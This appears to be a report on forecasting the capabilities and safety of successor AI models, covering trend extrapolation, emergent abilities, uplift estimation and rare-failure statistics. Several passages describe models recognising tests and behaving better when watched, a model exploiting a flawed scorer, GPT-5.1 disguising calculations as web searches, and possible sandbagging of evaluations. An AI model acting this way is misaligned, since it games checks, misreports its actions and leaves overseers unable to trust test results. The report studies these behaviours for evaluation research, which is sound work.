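The best models crossed the flat stretch at about the time METR's trend appeared to speed up. GPT-4o (May 2024) had a time horizon of around 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had one of about an hour. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the time-horizon scale. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because the common benchmark scale, which doesn't use human times, also shows faster progress from 2024. The flat stretch can't explain the rapid growth since early 2025, because the best models had already passed it by then.

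Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as a thermometer does. Because a thermometer's steps are equal, we can say that one day warmed up twice as fast as another. Capability scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better, which we need to know to tell whether progress is accelerating. For some tasks, such as making a scientific breakthrough, the step from never succeeding to occasionally succeeding matters far more than any later gain.

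If Lewis is right, nobody can state a rate at which AI in general is improving, but forecasters can still extrapolate within limits. They can predict a model's score without claiming that each point stands for a fixed amount of real ability. The distance to a danger threshold becomes even harder to judge, however, because the last few points before it could represent a much larger or smaller gain in ability than the same number of points lower on the scale.

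### Has progress sped up?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that capability growth sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on its scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated version of that scale, and put the increase at 90%. It also found a 40% increase in the growth rate of METR's time horizon, starting in October 2024. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models.

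Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that one measure, an index based on a test called WeirdML V2, didn't speed up. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not concentrated their new training on such conditions, which may be why a single straight line still fitted the index best.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a forecast made as if in September 2024, deliberately chosen as the worst moment because it was just before the first reasoning models. The forecast was only slightly too low over the following year. It is harder to detect a change like the one in 2024 while it is happening. In simulated data, the paper's method usually noticed a doubling of pace within two or three months, but when the pace had not changed, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

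The evidence for a second acceleration comes mostly from inside two companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data. Cotra (2026) summarises the main findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*; Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. On an internal version of the Epoch index, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as they had before. METR thought AI was probably most of the reason the faster pace was continuing. The estimate is loose, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) note in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3.

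Outsiders can't check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone would support a different reading, in which there was a single jump at Mythos and the pace was otherwise unchanged, but thinks evidence from the unreleased models rules this out.

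How to extend the trend line depends on why progress sped up. If a better training method raised the pace once, the new line is steeper but still straight. If AI is doing more of the research, each model helps build the next one faster, and the line curves upwards.

Cotra estimates how much help researchers would need to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If computing power is still growing at the same rate, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, methods improve only with the square root of the researchers' speed, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easier discoveries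 sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about twelve times. Cotra's simplest extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, objected in November 2026 that the public record fits the one-off explanation. OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Each company therefore had one change of pace, and Anthropic's might be the same shift to large-scale reasoning training, arriving later. This explains the public data at least as well as Cotra's account does. METR may have had good reasons to prefer the other explanation, but they are among the redacted parts.

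OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, an earlier stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

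gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation. On this account OpenAI had failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work, and in early 2026 it solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. A company that is catching up will slow down when it has caught up, so extending the steep part of the line would give far too high a forecast. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that other explanations should have to beat it.

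Even a real change in pretraining may not show up in what finished models can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, illustrates how much this later training can matter with the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149.

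Epoch AI's and METR's general capability indexes have shown no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers. Until someone explains the mismatch, the loss figures are a reason to raise the upper end of a forecast's range, but a weak reason to multiply the slope by seven.

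### The forecasters' record

At the start of 2025, the AI Digest ran a survey asking people to predict the best benchmark scores at the end of the year. Epoch AI later reviewed the answers of the 421 forecasters, most of whom had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
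| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

This is a good record for a lead time of a year. Forecasting was a little easier than it looks from the table, because OpenAI's o3 raised several of the starting scores before many people had answered, including FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. The RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and a stronger model might have scored above the forecast.

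The largest error, 20 percentage points, was in cybersecurity. Epoch AI found two likely causes in the reasons some forecasters gave. Some thought the test was hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that would make their models look dangerous. The forecasters also underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion a year when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to High, which it did.

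A good median can hide poor individual forecasts. Carlini (2025) asked readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, many of which called for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer. It was too early to score the forecasts, but on how well AI would do in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be right, whatever happened. Readers gave these narrow ranges even though they could have answered 0% to 100%. Ranges that narrow are little help in judging the largest gain a successor might make.

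Ajeya Cotra, who placed third of the 421 forecasters in the survey for 2025, gave a wide range for 2026 that still proved too low. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The best model then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. On March 5, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and replaced it with a guess of more than 100 hours.

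Most of the difference comes from the choice of doubling time. If the time horizon was five hours when Opus 4.5 was released in November 2025, the 196-day doubling time puts it at about 20 hours at the end of 2026. The 165-day doubling time that METR was giving at the time of the forecast for models since 2023 puts it at about 26 hours. Two weeks after the forecast, METR published revised doubling times of 131 and 89 days, which give about 41 and 109 hours respectively.

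Cotra also questions whether such numbers will keep their meaning. Several colleagues can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but a project of several months is mostly a collection of shorter jobs. A model that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by dividing them up and keeping good records. Its time horizon could then rise sharply without a matching gain in skill. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, since dividing a project well is itself difficult.

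Forecasts have also been too high. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* (August 2025) reported that the very fast progress he had considered possible for that year had not happened. His forecast for 2026 was too low. According to Mowshowitz, he expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, well below what METR then estimated at Anthropic.

Others also missed this change. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. In November, growth was still about tenfold a year. Lifland and colleagues, who had built a detailed model of AI speeding up its own development, worked out from METR's report that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the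 chance of such a speedup below 4%. They then brought their forecasts for automated AI research forward to 2027, and those forecasts now rely heavily on an estimate that METR itself considers very uncertain.

Some short-term forecasts have worked well, including one about a danger threshold. In February 2025, Anthropic wrote in its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* that there was a substantial chance its next model would need the company's third level of safeguards, which is intended for models that could seriously help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was over the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. Anthropic made both the forecast and the decision that fulfilled it, so this is weaker evidence of foresight than a correct prediction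 of someone else's test. But the forecast did not depend on knowing exactly how fast capabilities were improving, and it gave Anthropic three months' notice that its old safeguards might not be enough.

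## When a successor is built or behaves differently

Forecasters who extend a trend line treat each new model as a stronger version of earlier ones. Many successors fit that description, because their developer trained a larger model in much the same way and it got better at much the same things. Others differ in kind, for example because the developer used a new training method, allowed far more computing time for each answer, or connected the model to new tools. A successor may also respond differently to being tested.

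How much such a difference matters depends on the forecaster's evidence. A forecaster who uses tests relies on a link between something testers can observe, such as a score, and an ability they haven't observed yet. That link should still hold if the new model is merely stronger, but in a new kind of model the same score may go with a much greater ability.

The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, differed in kind from earlier models on some measures but hardly differed on others. A forecast on the common benchmark scale, made as if just before they arrived, was only slightly too low a year later. But a method that estimated ability by comparing models' written solutions gave badly wrong estimates.

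### Predicting hard tasks from easy ones

That method comes from *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, an October 2026 study by researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and several other institutions. After a test saturates, testers still have a transcript of every solution, including the model's reasoning and its use of tools. Two models may both solve an equation, one directly and the other after several failed attempts. The researchers wanted to know whether such differences on easy questions predict how models will do on harder ones.

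The researchers grouped past models by the half-year of their release and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. The main test covered 16 new models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, and used seven or eight earlier models as the reference for each set of eight. The questions came from benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

The researchers then divided the questions into two sets. Questions that the three strongest reference models all answered correctly counted as saturated, and the rest went into a harder set. The researchers gave the prediction methods only correct solutions to saturated questions, so the predictions couldn't rely on the number of right answers. They calculated each new model's true ability from its results on the harder set, using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of models and the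 difficulty of questions together.

The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two transcripts and judges which shows more ability. The researchers turned these comparisons into ability estimates using the reference models, whose abilities they already knew. The average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for the baseline, a 5.3-fold reduction. Squaring exaggerates the improvement, since the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5 in the study's units of ability. The baseline was also easy to beat because it gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, as if progress had stopped.

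Pairwise judging did best in coding and cybersecurity, the only subjects in which its advantage over the baseline was statistically significant. In cybersecurity, hiding either the model's reasoning or its tool use from the judges roughly quadrupled the squared error. Companies often keep their best models' reasoning secret, which could limit the method where it would be most useful. In coding, however, the method beat the baseline for all six closed models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol, even with their reasoning hidden.

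The researchers also checked whether predictions got worse for models far ahead of the strongest reference model. Predictions from pairwise judging showed no sign of this in any of the four subjects, while those from every other method they tried did get worse. They had few models, so they could have missed a modest effect. Still, this is good evidence that a successor's ability can be predictable when the successor is merely stronger.

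The mathematics results from early 2025 were very different. Among that period's eight new models, the squared error was 0.24 for the three that did not reason at length and 6.20 for the five that did. The judges underestimated the measured ability of all five reasoning models, by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The researchers then removed the long reasoning text in case it had confused the judges. The error fell to 3.37, a change that could have been chance, and was still far higher than for the other models. The way the reasoning models solved easy problems did not show how well they would solve hard ones.

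Reasoning models do not explain every failure. The researchers repeated the mathematics and science predictions for five half-years, ten tests in all, and pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of them. Three of the failures were in mathematics (early 2024, early 2025 and early 2026) and one was in science (late 2024). The baseline is harder to beat in a half-year of slow progress, so some of these failures may have involved only small errors. But a forecaster could not have known beforehand which half-years the method would fail in.

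Pairwise judging also needs the new model's own transcripts, so it can't assess a model that nobody has trained. It would be most useful to a developer that has just trained a model and has no test hard enough to measure it. Forecasters who reason from a tested model to its successor would mainly get a better estimate of the tested model's ability.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

The argument over whether abilities appear suddenly is older than reasoning models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters got almost nothing right on a set of arithmetic problems, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating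 from smaller models. If dangerous abilities appear this way, testers could find no trace of one in model A and then find it fully developed in model B.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. An all-or-nothing rule gives no credit for a long sum with one wrong digit. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, they found that more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities occurred under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that strict scoring could disguise steady progress, but thought it could not explain every case.

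A little arithmetic shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Suppose a task has L steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the whole task. If mistakes are independent, the probability of completing the task is:

P = p^L

For a task of 50 steps, this gives:

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
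| 99% | 61% |

A model's score would rise by nine percentage points from the top row to the bottom on a test that gave partial credit, but on a test that counted only completed tasks, a model would go from failing almost every time to succeeding more than half the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation therefore makes the jump easier to predict, but the jump is still real. An attacker who gets 45 of 50 steps right may achieve nothing, so for many harms the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. Testers who measured the success rate on each step would have seen it rise from 90% to 95% and then 98%, and could have warned that success on the whole task was close. They would have had much less warning if they had recorded only whole attacks.

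Averaging over many tasks can also hide a jump. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and any given model either always fails or always completes each one. If every new model completes five more tasks than the last, the average score rises steadily by five points. A forecaster could predict the next score very accurately and still not know which five tasks the next model will master. If one of the tasks is dangerous, the forecaster could not tell from the trend when a model will first complete it.

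*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) complicates the step-by-step calculation. It tested whether models could carry out the steps of long tasks when given all the knowledge and plans they needed. Accuracy on each step fell as the tasks went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models still showed this effect, but letting models reason before each answer reduced it. A test of single steps could miss this change in kind, so a forecaster who relied on older models to predict long-task success from single-step success would have been too pessimistic about reasoning models.

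Jumps can come from chance in training as well as from scoring rules. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the same models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks, the results fell into two groups, with some runs learning the ability and others not. The chance of a successful run rose gradually as models grew, but someone who looked at only one run of each size could see a sudden breakthrough. The pattern remained under scoring rules that gave partial credit. Developers can rarely afford to train their largest models more than once, so they see only one of the possible outcomes.

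Howe's experiments with tiny models give more reason for optimism. Howe found warning signs inside the models which, though not always reliable, suggest that an ability that appears suddenly in test scores may still be predictable from other measurements. But it is hard to know what to measure before any model has shown the ability.

### From benchmark scores to help with harm

Even a correct forecast of a successor's scores leaves open how much the model would help a person do harm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call this help harmful capability uplift and measure it as a ratio:

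U = HAI / H

HAI is how well people do on a task with the model, and H is how well they do with ordinary tools such as a search engine. A ratio of 1 means the model makes no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with it.

Measuring U requires an experiment with human participants, which can take months to plan, run and analyse. By then the developer may have released another model. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, with a regression of this form:

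U ~ β1·BM1 + β2·BM2 + … + βn·BMn

Each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each coefficient β is the change in predicted uplift when that score rises by one point and the others stay the same. Researchers would estimate the coefficients from older models that have both benchmark scores and results from human experiments. They would then put a new model's scores into the equation, which costs far less than running another experiment. They would keep human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a preset limit.

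Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the coefficient for a graduate-level biology exam is 0.03. If a new model scores 70% where its predecessor scored 60%, and nothing else changes, its predicted uplift is 0.3 higher. For cyberattacks, the researchers would use other benchmarks, such as tests of general coding and of writing code that exploits a flaw.

Vaccaro and colleagues intend the equation for a "new minor model version", which is usually more of the same. The coefficients describe how scores and uplift moved together in past models, and several changes could break that connection:

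- The exam could saturate. A model that already scores 95% can gain only five more points, so the exam can add at most 0.15 to the predicted uplift, however much more the next model can do.
- A developer could train a model for the exam. The score, and with it the predicted uplift, would then rise without the model becoming any more useful to an attacker.
- A model could gain new tools. If the old model explained a procedure to a novice and the new one carries out part of it, people will get more help from the new model even if both score the same on the exam.
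- People without the model could become more capable as ordinary tools improve. H would then rise and U would fall, even if people using the model were as dangerous as before.

If people could not do the task at all without the model, H is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. The regression also could not predict this case, because its scores and coefficients always add up to a finite number.

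In any case, there is little data for estimating the coefficients. Vaccaro and colleagues' review of public studies contains nine uplift ratios, from five sources and several tasks. They range from 0.94, where people did slightly worse with AI, to 2.5. Even similar studies can produce different results. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an uplift of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, but its report on the Claude 4 models gave 1.5 for the same older model on the same kind of task. That gap of 0.6 is three times the increase from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 in the later report. A regression fitted to numbers like these could easily attribute differences between studies to differences between models.

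Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to find out why AI improves people's performance. A model might supply information that people lack, speed up work they could already do, or suggest approaches they wouldn't have considered. Knowing which of these happens would help a forecaster judge when to stop using old coefficients. If earlier models helped mainly by supplying information and a successor helps by doing the work, the old experiments measured a different process, and the developer needs a new experiment.

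### Models that recognise a test

Comparing two models' results also assumes that both respond to the test in the same way. That has become harder to assume as models have learned to recognise tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to sort records into real use and evaluations, labelled 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of the material from traditional tests as evaluations.

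Models' ability to recognise tests can change quickly from one generation to the next. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported a research laboratory's finding that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that its test scenario was probably fictional.

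A developer can change how a successor behaves without intending to. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a joint post from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that models' reasoning about tests and oversight grew during training meant to improve capabilities. More of the same training can therefore produce a model that is different in kind for the purposes of a safety test.

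*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment comparing two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable on a task that tempts them to cheat by taking a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
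|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Without the added sentence, the newer model cheated about 40% less often than its predecessor, and with the sentence it cheated 87% less often. The apparent improvement depends heavily on how obvious the test is, and neither comparison measures how often the models cheat in ordinary use.

peralice did the work in a couple of days, measured this effect on only one task, and calls the results very tentative. Another comparison points the same way. On peralice's own benchmark of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system, it exploited the flaw. peralice's impression was that the two models exploited weak scoring about equally often. So the newer model may have improved most on the tasks that looked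 most like traps.

Safety tests can make a new model look less safe than it is in real use, even though models might be expected to behave better when they recognise a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests at OpenAI with similar decisions in real use. They studied long tasks in which an AI agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

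Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling the models they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the test's objective changed the success rate substantially, and it moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. This may be compatible with peralice's result, because the sentence that peralice added mentioned measuring agents' behaviour, so Fable 5.2 got a hint about the objective as well as learning that this was a test. The two experiments also used different companies' models, which may respond differently.

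Suppose model A misunderstands a safety test and model B identifies its purpose. B could score much better even if both would make the same decisions in real use. A developer who took the higher score as an improvement in safety would be mistaking B's skill at interpreting tests for safer behavior. This effect can make a new model look either better or worse, so forecasters can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

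Vaccaro and colleagues warn that a model might also sandbag capability evaluations, deliberately doing badly to hide what it can do. If model B did this and model A did not, the tests would understate B's gain over A, and B could look safely below a danger threshold it had already passed. A failure would then be even weaker evidence than usual, but a success would still be good evidence, because a model can't fake breaking into a system when testers check the result properly.

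OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) treats models' recognition of tests as part of the wider question of whether a test result holds outside the test. The company describes fixed tests of known risks as only one way it measures whether models behave as intended. It also monitors models during training and in use, and runs adversarial audits that put their behaviour under stress.

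One of these other methods, deployment simulation, directly addresses the comparison between generations. It replays past conversations, as OpenAI also did before releasing Sol. Because the conversations are real, they contain little that would mark them as a test. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

OpenAI checked the method on about 1.3 million conversations with its GPT-5 series of reasoning models, from August 2025 to March 2026. Before releasing one of these models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded predictions for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour. Across the series, the predictions were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times bigger. For behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation did better than assuming that the new model would behave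 like the old one, and better than OpenAI's existing tests with deliberately difficult prompts.

The simulation could also find behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the calculation as a search. OpenAI found that automated checks of simulated conversations would have caught this before release. This was the only new kind of misbehaviour the company identified in the ChatGPT conversations it studied, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence that simulation would catch other new kinds.

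OpenAI has extended the method to agents that write software, using 120,000 sessions in which its own employees worked with GPT-5.4. A new model can't safely repeat old actions on live systems, so another language model simulates the tools' responses. When the simulating model had access to the original files and records of past tool use, a model asked to tell simulated sessions from real ones did little better than chance. In these simulations, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

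Deployment simulation works best when people use the new model much as they used the old one. A more capable model, or one with new tools, may attract requests that don't appear in the old model's conversations. OpenAI found that such changes in use caused less of the error than flaws in the simulation did, but its evidence comes mainly from closely related models released within a few months of one another. The company also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

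## Why small errors about ability become large errors about rare harms

The failures behind a severe harm may be far rarer than anything OpenAI's deployment simulation can measure. The rarer a failure is, the more a small mistake about the model distorts the estimate of its probability. A forecaster who slightly underestimates a successor may be nearly right about what it usually does and still be wrong by a factor of 40 about what it does once in 30,000 attempts.

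### Why the tail moves more than the average

Suppose many people try to use a model for an attack. How far each attempt gets depends on luck, the attacker's skill and the model's help. Suppose also that the results follow a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that arises when many small influences add up. About two-thirds of attempts fall within one standard deviation of the average. Finally, suppose an attempt causes severe harm only if it gets at least four standard deviations further than average.

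If a better model moves the whole curve up by one standard deviation, the share of attempts above the old average rises from 50% to 84%, while the share that causes severe harm becomes about 43 times as large.

| Standard deviations above the old average | Chance before | Chance after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 16% | 50% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 16% | 7 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 17 |
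| 4 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 43 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 110 |

The ratio grows because a normal curve falls by a larger proportion with each equal step away from its average. A small upward shift of δ standard deviations multiplies the chance of passing a point k standard deviations above the old average by roughly e^(kδ). A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation raises the share of attempts above the old average from 50% to 60%, a change that a test could easily miss, but it nearly triples the share more than four standard deviations above that average.

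An error about the spread can do as much damage, even if the estimate of the average is correct. If a new tool helps skilled attackers and confuses unskilled ones, the average attempt may get no further than before, and testers who reported only the average would see no change. But if the standard deviation grows by a quarter, about 22 times as many attempts pass the same point.

Many real quantities have heavier tails than the normal curve, so extreme results are more common. This often happens when one event helps cause the next, as in an epidemic or the spread of a computer worm. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is a standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution. When it is scaled to have the same average and standard deviation as the normal curve, 2.0% of results lie more than two standard deviations above the average, compared with 2.3% for the normal curve. But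 0.31% lie more than four standard deviations above the average, nearly 100 times the normal curve's share.

With the heavier tail, raising the average by one standard deviation only increases that 0.31% to 0.69%. So a heavy tail makes a forecast less sensitive to errors about the model's ability. But a forecaster who wrongly assumes a normal curve already underestimates the probability by a factor of 100, and could hardly detect the mistake from results two standard deviations out.

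### What a clean test record proves

A developer can avoid assuming any curve by running the model many times and counting the failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The true rate may be zero, but a rate of 0.1% would also fit the record and would produce about 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

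Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can give an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has. A small trial produces a high bound whether or not the drug is dangerous. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. In AI tests, another model often checks for failures. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

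The trials also have to be independent. If a developer runs 100 prompts 30 times each, and the model always treats a given prompt the same way, the 3,000 trials count as only 100 and the bound is 3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a worse case, in which a model detects that it is being tested and follows a single strategy throughout. More prompts then add little, because all the results depend on that one strategy. The paper also proves that if harm is rare enough, a clean test of any practical size cannot be informative evidence of safety, however varied its prompts. Stricter scoring that also counts borderline answers is a partial solution, because it makes the event more common and may make it frequent enough to measure.

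Testing a model on one answer per request can miss harmful responses that appear when it answers the same request many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without trying to trick them. When they took only each model's most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

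Angell and colleagues then had another model reword each request 25 times without changing its meaning. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the most effective rewording. A test that found no harmful answers to the original wording would have been accurate for that wording, but almost useless for predicting what users would get by asking in their own words.

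A clean record therefore covers one model, one set of prompts and one way of scoring. To apply the bound to a successor, a developer would have to show that the failure rate hasn't risen, and the trials contain no evidence about that.

Developers can make large errors about rates even when they already have the new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 in detail. The largest error was for the fake web searches first seen in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases in 100,000 conversations, but the measured rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from flaws in the simulation, which engineers can reduce. Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the model before it.

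These were fairly common failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at all is about 10%. They suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where trouble is likely and then correcting for the bias, but add that this would still miss a danger that arises only from an ability of the new model that the old conversations never called for.

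### Forecasting rare outputs from a small sample

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three standard patterns, whatever the middle of the distribution looks like. A forecaster can therefore fit a pattern to the largest values seen in tests and extend it to larger ones.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this to language models. The work came mostly from Anthropic. They gave each query an elicitation probability p, which is the chance that the model's answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query can have a probability of one in 10,000 and look perfectly safe in an ordinary test. They then converted each probability into a score:

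ψ = −log(−log p)

If the tail follows the pattern they expected, called a Gumbel distribution, the score that only one query in n exceeds rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

Q(n) = a + b·log n

They estimated a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and extended the line to a much larger number of queries.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10^−6), and the top 0.1% have at least one in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as the queries become ten times rarer. If this trend continues in a straight line, the exponent shrinks by a third at each further tenfold step, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about once in 60 tries, although no query in the test came close to that rate.

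Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each substance. They compared it with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, including the ordinary ones. The table shows the methods' average errors as multiples, converted from the logarithmic scale used in the study.

| What they forecast | Error when fitting the tail | Error when fitting all queries |
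|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 20-fold | 320-fold |

The middle row is the clearest evidence that a curve can fit ordinary results and fail badly in the tail. The simpler method also tended to err in the dangerous direction, underestimating the worst query's probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

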